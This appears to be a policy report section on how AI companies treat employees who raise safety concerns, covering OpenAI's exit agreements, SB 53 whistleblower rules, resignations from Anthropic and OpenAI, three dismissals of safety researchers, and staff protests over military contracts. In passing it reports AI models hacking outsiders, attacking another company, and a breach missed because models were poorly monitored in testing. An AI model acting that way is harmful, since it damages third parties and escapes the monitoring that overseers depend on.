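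Some of the draft's safety rules were stronger than those in a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and others were weaker. It would also have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group whose president is one of the index's seven reviewers, said it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous model. He also criticised a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later walked that letter back.

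In a long reply to Calvin, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the draft better, but said that the sacrifices it had made for safety over the past year far outweighed Calvin's list. He cited SB 53 and the company's strict biological safeguards, which he said had blocked possible attempts to misuse Claude for bioweapons. Mowshowitz agrees that these sacrifices were large, though he thinks circumstances left Anthropic no choice in several cases.

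Anthropic's record on legislation is clearly better than OpenAI's, since it has backed binding rules and suffered politically for doing so. But it has also asked for weaker enforcement in bills it later supported. A federal law could reasonably replace differing state laws if it were at least as strict. OpenAI's 2025 proposal did not meet that standard because it relied on voluntary cooperation, and Anthropic's draft met it only in part.

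## How companies treat staff who object

Auditors and regulators mostly see what a company shows them, so they depend on its employees to tell them what is missing. How a company treats employees who object therefore affects how much outsiders can learn.

### The routes for an objection

Suppose a researcher finds, a week before a launch, that a simple trick gets past the new model's safeguards. She can object in several ways:

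| Route | What protects her | What deters her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her manager | Raising faults is part of her job | The manager may want the launch and decides on her promotion |
| Internal hotline | Anonymity, and rules against retaliation | So few people know the details that executives may guess who called |
| The board | The same rules, in most cases | Directors hear mainly from executives and may not act in time |
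| A regulator | Whistleblower law | She has to judge whether the danger fits the law |
| An outside safety group | The company's permission, if she has it | Confidentiality terms |
| The press | Little except anonymity | Dismissal, and possibly a lawsuit |
| Resignation | She is free to leave | She loses unvested equity, and her confidentiality terms still apply |

Most objections probably go no further than a manager or an executive, and that can end badly. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to OpenAI. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the letter, executives answered that slower testing would delay the launches. OpenAI has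 since replayed the incident with its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. If the letter is accurate, the two employees raised a valid concern through the proper channel.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing some staff for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates. If a company dismisses someone who made a report, that person must show that the report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

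SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A training engineer who notices a safety fault may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 also doesn't protect conversations with journalists or nonprofits such as METR.

Federal law also protects staff who report that a listed company has misled its investors, and this protection has covered Anthropic's staff since November. In Britain, where much of Google DeepMind works, the law protects workers who report dangers to health and safety, but it sets stricter conditions for going to the press.

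### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. If they refused, OpenAI could cancel their vested equity, which they had already earned, or exclude them from its tender offers.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left that April. He expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms on 17 May, days after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it.

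Piper then published company documents that made it harder to believe Altman hadn't known. He had signed the 2023 papers that gave OpenAI's holding company this power over equity, and other executives had signed exit letters that spelled out the threat. Altman may have signed without reading closely. But OpenAI had given some former employees only seven days to decide and had pressed people who asked for more time, so at least part of the company's management knew how the clause worked.

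On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had promised not to criticise them.

Altman's point that nobody had lost equity is a weak defence, because a company has no need to carry out a threat if everyone complies. The ban on mentioning the agreement made matters worse, because outsiders who noticed that few former employees criticised OpenAI could easily have concluded that staff left happy.

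On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still there. They argued that whistleblower law mostly covers illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to promise four things:

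1. Not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or use vested equity to punish it.
2. To set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

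OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed, and pointed to its anonymous hotline. The fourth promise is the hardest for any company to make, because it lets an employee decide that the internal channels have failed. But without it, the company decides how far a warning can go.

Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from approaching federal regulators. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, asked Altman what he had changed so that staff could approach them without penalty, according to the Press Herald (2024). Grassley also asked for copies of the new agreements and records of employees' requests to make disclosures, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of his letter.

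### What the companies promise now

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy that October. Staff can take a concern to a manager, to the legal or personnel department or to the hotline. The policy bans retaliation and confirms that staff have the right to contact regulators. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, though OpenAI had done so only after the scandal.

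In 2024, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that staff could report breaches anonymously and that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns. Some of its earlier severance agreements had contained such clauses. That July, one of its co-founders said the company would not enforce them against people with safety concerns.

Meta and Google, which sets the rules for DeepMind, have codes of conduct for their whole workforce, with anonymous helplines and bans on retaliation. Companies usually write such codes with fraud and harassment in mind, and a claim that a model is too dangerous to release is harder to investigate. In March 2025 an arbitrator temporarily barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Meta, from promoting her critical book about the company, because she had agreed not to disparage it when she signed her severance agreement.

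Employees probably learn more from what happens to a colleague who speaks up than from any policy. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode accused OpenAI of intimidating his group, which had worked on SB 53 (Fortune, 2025). Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company over it and wrote that he might be risking his career. OpenAI kept him and later gave him a new title, and he left voluntarily in July 2026.

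### Two resignations from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until February 2026. According to the blog post *The Safety Exodus*, he wrote in his resignation letter that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, not only from AI. Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

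Sharma had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, so he was in a good position to see such pressures. But he didn't name a decision, a release or a broken rule. His letter is good evidence that he was unhappy, but readers can learn little from it about what Anthropic did. Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI the same week, objected to the company's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, a complaint that readers could assess for themselves. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that she explained it in The New York Times.

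Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that Coxon said OpenAI's staff hadn't deeply absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed that no rival would be as responsible.

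His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026). He urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what staff believe. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to develop one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

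Anthropic didn't immediately respond to reporters. It had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", and its later pause on releasing new models is some evidence that it meant this. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* also notes that Amodei, unlike the rest of the industry, had called for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced models.

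Hubinger and Marks make Coxon's account much stronger. They had good reason to protect their employer's reputation, yet they wrote under their own names while leading teams there, which suggests they didn't expect to lose their jobs for it. They agree with Coxon about the danger but disagree about whether to stay, mostly because of the old argument that someone less careful would otherwise lead. Coxon's resignation shows that a person can know the company well, accept its view of the risk and still reject its conclusion, though it adds nothing new to that argument.

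### OpenAI's three dismissals

On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which said the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends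 firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

The company didn't publish the details, but some came out anyway:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the breach. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. According to the letter, internal policies for the investigation were still developing at the time and he made every effort to follow them.
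- Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She had access for recruiting, and says she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable to monitors. The letter says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests.

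OpenAI gave a different account to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describing a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the breach. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported later in October that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, were set to disappear. The dismissed researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

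Disappearing messages are common among people who work on security, but they destroy evidence that could have cleared the three. The two sides may agree about much of what happened. Balesni did share material with outsiders, so the question is whether it was still sensitive after his edits. The letter says only that the three don't "believe" they went beyond their jobs and that Korbak "did his best", which is weaker than saying that nobody broke a rule.

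Achiam, who had left OpenAI by then, made perhaps the fairest comment. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that he didn't think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret, but said the kind of information they had supposedly mishandled mattered a great deal. A leaked design could help a competitor or a foreign government, but an edited summary of a safety problem probably couldn't. OpenAI could show the evidence to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, or to an outside lawyer, and publish only their conclusion.

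SB 53 might not help the three even if their account is right. Korbak spoke to his employer's investigator and Balesni to people at other companies, and neither audience is on the law's list of protected recipients. The three would have a better case if they had also raised a qualifying danger with a superior and could show that this contributed to their dismissal.

In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and set a deadline of 13 November for answers. The researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR hasn't come true. METR was among the groups that began on-site assessments at OpenAI that November. The damage to informal contact between safety researchers is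 harder to measure and may well last longer.

### David Robinson's resignation

Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October, two days after news of the dismissals broke. He had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appear, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. He wanted precautions more like those in nuclear power and aviation.

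OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had done both that summer, but the pauses came after its models had attacked another company. Robinson complains about this order of events.

His essay is more useful than most resignation letters because his job let him compare a dozen launches. He also blames the company's culture more than its rules, some of which he wrote. OpenAI could follow the framework fully and still fail his test if staff hurrying towards the next launch rush through each safety step.

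### Protest over military contracts

Google's staff have mostly objected in groups. In 2018 thousands signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons.

In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind staff, about 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter asking its leaders to investigate whether militaries were using its technology through Google's cloud business. They also asked DeepMind to cut off any military users and set up a body to prevent military use in future. When Time revealed the letter that August, employees said they had received no meaningful response. DeepMind's chief operating officer had told a staff meeting that the laboratory would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, but this did not address what Google's cloud customers might do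 with its models.

Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government. The company said they had disrupted the workplace, while the organisers said some of those dismissed had only watched. Less than a year later, Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 DeepMind employees in London were trying to join the Communication Workers Union, and that at least five people had resigned over the military work. A union would make dismissals riskier for Google, but British law gives a recognised union the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, not over which customers the company serves. In February 2026, hundreds of Google employees and a smaller group at OpenAI signed another letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their employers to refuse the Pentagon the same uses of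 AI that Anthropic had refused.

The 2018 protest against Maven worked when the contract was small and Google's leaders were unsure about military work. By 2025 the leaders had made up their minds, and objections from 5% of a laboratory's staff could not change them. OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 because nearly all of them threatened to leave at once.

### How much these accounts can prove

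The exit agreements are the best-established of these cases, because Piper had the documents and OpenAI admitted what was in them. Coxon's description of his colleagues' beliefs is the next best established, since two of them confirmed it. The reasons for the October dismissals remain uncertain because each side describes evidence the public can't see. Companies sometimes have good reasons to stay silent about a former employee, such as privacy or a possible lawsuit, but they can also use those reasons to conceal a bad decision.

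These objections also include both what people saw and what they predict. Robinson knows how OpenAI prepared its safety reports. Working at a laboratory makes him and Coxon better informed about whether superintelligence will kill everyone, but neither can observe that, so their views don't settle the question.

Critics complain that some people who leave AI companies on grounds of conscience got rich before leaving. 凤凰网 relays a proposal that everyone who leaves for this reason should disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. This would be useful, but wealth doesn't make a warning false. Wealth mainly affects who can afford to give a warning, so the public probably hears too little from junior staff with unvested shares.

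People who leave also select themselves, so the number of public resignations is weak evidence of how many colleagues agree with them. Anthropic's 5,300 employees would produce about five public letters if 5% of them thought the company was reckless and one in 50 of those spoke out, or if half of them thought so and one in 500 of those spoke out.

A survey of laboratory staff could tell these cases apart. The 2022 AI Impacts survey that Nolan cites is a poor substitute because it polled machine learning researchers in general. The typical respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Most people invited didn't reply, and the survey couldn't show whether respondents' own employers ignored warnings.

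Petitions at least provide a count of the employees who support a statement. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, about 9% of the company's headcount in March, or 5% of the 8,000 it planned to have by the end of the year. Signing carried little risk because OpenAI had endorsed the statement, but most employees didn't sign. Some disagreed, some were probably too busy and some may have been afraid, and the petition doesn't show how many had each reason.

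The outside auditors that the leading American companies have agreed to hire by 31 December could run an anonymous survey asking every employee whether they have raised a safety concern in the past year, what happened next, and whether they would do it again.
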